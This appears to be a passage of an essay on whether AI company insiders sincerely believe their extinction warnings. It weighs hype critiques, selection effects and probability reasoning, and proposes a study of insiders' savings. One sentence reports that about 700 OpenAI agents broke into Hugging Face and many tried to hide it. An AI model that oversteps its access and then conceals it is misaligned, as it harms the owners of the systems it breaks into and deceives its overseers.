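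After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, several critics argued that warnings of extinction help the companies that give them. Two of them saw the warnings as hype. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) reasoned that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can presumably answer work emails. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) added that stories of rogue AI impress investors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of extinction lets executives avoid questions about data centres and AI weapons. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggested that scared governments will pass regulations that rich companies can meet but newcomers can't.

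All of these could be true even if every warning were sincere. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and Lennard sets aside the question of what the executives believe. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour says he does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. These critics mostly disagree with the insiders about the danger and about who profits from talking about it. It isn't clear that the warnings raise share prices, since Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during that month's round of warnings.

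The dates count against the stronger accusation, that the companies made the story up. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the story as one that the AI industry has imposed. But Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page debate from October 2013 about the dangers of superintelligence, in which Dario Amodei took part. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he was already warning of an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Even Seymour traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and says that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015.

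So Amodei did not invent his fear to sell a product. He could still choose when and how forcefully to voice it, and a belief that began sincerely may last longer if it is profitable. The early dates are strong evidence of where his worry came from, but weaker evidence of why he, as chief executive, repeats it in the months before a stock market listing.

Alexander also argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, by Katja Grace and colleagues. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion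 and says he isn't worried, though he would have as much reason as anyone to give warnings if they reliably helped sell AI.

The survey is good evidence that the worry doesn't depend on owning shares, but weaker evidence of how common the worry is, because worried researchers may be more likely to respond. Hinton is not quite an outsider, because he worked at Google until 2023, though he left so he could speak freely.

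Staff's internal arguments should be better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarises an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. According to those sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable models, and some debate whether to train new ones at all. Companies earn money by releasing models, so employees who talked about danger only for publicity would have little reason to argue against release internally. However, the sources were talking to a reporter, and calling a product "too dangerous to release" also makes it sound impressive. Benton, a former lab employee, describes many of his ex-colleagues as "terrified".

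### Whether a believer would quit

The remaining argument against the insiders is that someone who really thought her product had a 10% chance of killing everyone would stop making it. This follows only if she also thinks that her own work increases the danger, that her leaving would reduce it, and that the difference is worth what she would give up.

A higher estimate of the danger can strengthen the case for staying as well as the case for leaving. Suppose a safety researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks her presence lowers that risk by one part in 100,000. In a population of eight billion, staying then saves 8,000 lives on average. If she puts the risk at 50%, staying saves 40,000. If she thinks her presence raises the risk by the same proportion, staying causes 8,000 or 40,000 deaths instead. People who stay and people who leave can therefore agree about the size of the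 danger and disagree only about whether their own work increases or reduces it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

Carlsmith explained in unusual detail why he joined Anthropic. He thinks the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he thinks his own work could be worthwhile even if the company's was not. He also wrote that there is a serious chance Anthropic will play an important part in human extinction. In his opinion, no company has an adequate plan, the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk, and the only viable excuse for trying to build it is that somebody else would do so anyway.

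Any company can use that excuse, so it is worth testing whether people mean it. If five companies each build only because the other four would, all five would be content to stop together. So someone who sincerely reasons this way should support limits that bind everyone, including her employer. Carlsmith does support a global prohibition of the right kind. When he wrote, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. He had not signed it, because he wanted to think more about the condition on public support.

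Lennard reports that the chief executives Sam Altman, Amodei and Musk also urged a slowdown in September 2026. LaBossiere's theory predicts the same request, so we can't tell from the request alone whether it is sincere or self-interested. We could tell from the details of the rules they back. A rule that stops the largest companies from training stronger models hurts those companies most, whereas an expensive licence mainly hurts newcomers.

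Insiders could also say in advance what would make them stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal answer, which a reader quoted to Carlsmith. He would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade other companies or governments to act, or would only make people laugh. Observers could later check whether he had acted on the first part of his answer, but the second part leaves so much to judgement that almost any decision would be consistent with it.

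Money could distort these judgements. An Anthropic employee told other readers of Carlsmith's post that the value of his shares hardly entered his mind when he argued for things that would cost the company. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith accepts that decisions that favour safety can lose shareholders money, and he took the shares anyway, with a plan to reconsider. Others in the discussion thought friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing might distort a person's views more than shares do.

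People at risk of Huntington disease seemed to protect the belief that they were healthy. For a well-paid AI researcher, the comfortable belief may be that her own work makes AI safer, even if she doesn't think AI is safe. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the AI safety community, complains that its members accepted arguments of the form "this will make advanced AI go well" and almost never called out their misuse. Shares give insiders a reason to play down the danger, so their high estimates of it are fairly credible, but their opinion that it is best for them to stay is much less credible.

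Insiders' opinions also depend on who joins and who stays. Suppose 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction, and half of them think it is wrong to work for a company building the technology. That half stays away, or leaves as Benton and Coxon did. Almost all the worried people still inside will then say that working there helps, even if the argument for it is weak. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic is absorbing too many of the people who care about safety, which could lead to groupthink.

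Selection also affects what insiders' fear is evidence of. Benton says Hubinger sincerely believes his estimate of more than 10%, citing Hubinger's almost ten years of work on the problem, which began long before there was money in it. That history makes his sincerity more likely, but it also means he was worried before he saw any of Anthropic's private models, so his worry is weaker evidence that something inside the company is alarming. Fear would be stronger evidence of that if it came from someone who joined unafraid of AI and became afraid there.

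### Sincere people who were wrong

Camping's followers sincerely believed the world would end, and they were wrong. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes the same distinction between sincerity and accuracy in Coxon's case. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and valued his account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but he thinks the forecast is wrong.

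Insiders with secret information can all be wrong. In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In a memoir passage that Nielsen quotes, he recalls that he and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because they did not expect to live to collect the money. Ellsberg had just gained access to Air Force intelligence estimates that gave a dark picture of the Soviet Union, and his colleagues saw it the same way. The estimates greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, and Ellsberg lived to 92.

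So an insider's action is evidence about the future only to the extent that it reflects her belief and her belief tracks what will happen, and both links are uncertain. Suppose a listener gives a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe will happen within ten years, and that an insider would expect one 60% of the time if it were coming and 30% of the time if it were not. If he became certain that she sincerely expected a catastrophe, the odds he gives it should double, raising his estimate to about 9.5%. If he learned only that she had stopped saving, his estimate should rise to about 7%, using the rates in the pension example.

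Agreement among four insiders should count for more than one opinion but much less than four, because people who work in the same building and read the same forums don't form their opinions independently. RAND's analysts didn't either. If the four insiders were sincere and their opinions were independent, their agreement would, on the same assumptions, raise the 5% to 46%.

Waiting will not show whether most forecasts of extinction were right. The headline of the Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) is a question about whether to still invest in a pension, and the column's summary puts the odds of humans still existing by then at almost 90%. If people are alive in ten years, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance will have done almost as well as someone who gave it 0.1%, because they gave survival chances of 90% and 99.9%. The odds of a 50% forecast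 against the 0.1% one will have roughly halved. Survival will refute only those who were certain of the end, as Camping was.

A forecast can also look foolish because people acted on it. In reply to Annapurna, a forum member recalled the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and argued that they would have failed if software engineers had not worked hard to prevent it. If the catastrophe Soares is trying to prevent never comes, he may have been wrong, or people like him may have succeeded.

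Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI executives may back a slowdown for selfish reasons, but that ignoring a real danger because of who mentions it could be catastrophic. The best evidence about the danger comes from AI systems themselves. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide what they had done. That should change a listener's estimate of the danger more than how much any researcher has saved for a pension.

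### A better study

Nobody has yet tested whether AI insiders act on their beliefs using the method of Cheng and colleagues, who compared bankers with analysts. Part of that method would be easy to reuse. Researchers could take names from the author lists of leading AI companies' papers and look up their homes in American property records. They would need a comparison group of engineers of similar age and wealth at other technology firms. To separate the effect of belief from that of sudden wealth, they would also need safety researchers outside the companies, who have similar worries but don't own shares in them.

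Individual pension records are private, but American law requires large workplace plans to file public yearly accounts, including the number of participants and their total contributions. Anyone could use these to compare an AI company's plan with those of similar firms. The totals would show whether saving had fallen across the company, but not who had stopped or why, and a young, fast-growing workforce might save less anyway.

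The most valuable addition would be to record beliefs beforehand. Participants would state separately how likely they thought extinction, mass unemployment and great abundance were, and by when. With their consent, researchers would then follow their payroll and savings records for several years. Asking the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, would show how noisy the answers were. Keeping the answers within the study would remove most of the reason to impress an employer or the public.

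Recording beliefs would also let researchers detect a link between belief and saving with far fewer people. Suppose 30% of lab staff and 10% of other engineers expect a catastrophe, and 40% of believers and 10% of others stop saving, as in the pension example. Then 19% of lab staff and 13% of other engineers will have stopped, and a study would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If researchers knew who held the belief, they could compare believers with others directly, and about 30 of each would give the same chance.

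Two features of work at AI companies could help show cause and effect. First, some teams see a new model weeks before others, much as some places in Malawi got AIDS drugs sooner than others. If people who saw the model early changed their estimates and then their saving, the model would be the likely reason. Second, shares vest on fixed dates. If staff grew more confident that their employer was doing good as their first vesting date approached, and people without shares did not, self-serving belief would be a better explanation than new evidence.

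The researchers would have to decide in advance how much change to expect, because even a sincere believer may cut her saving only slightly, especially if she responds as weakly as the Vanguard investors did. A study that looked only for empty accounts would count her as a non-believer. Companies may also refuse to take part, and the staff who agree may be the ones with the least to hide. Where public records exist, researchers could check for this by comparing the homes and share sales of people who declined with those of people who took part.
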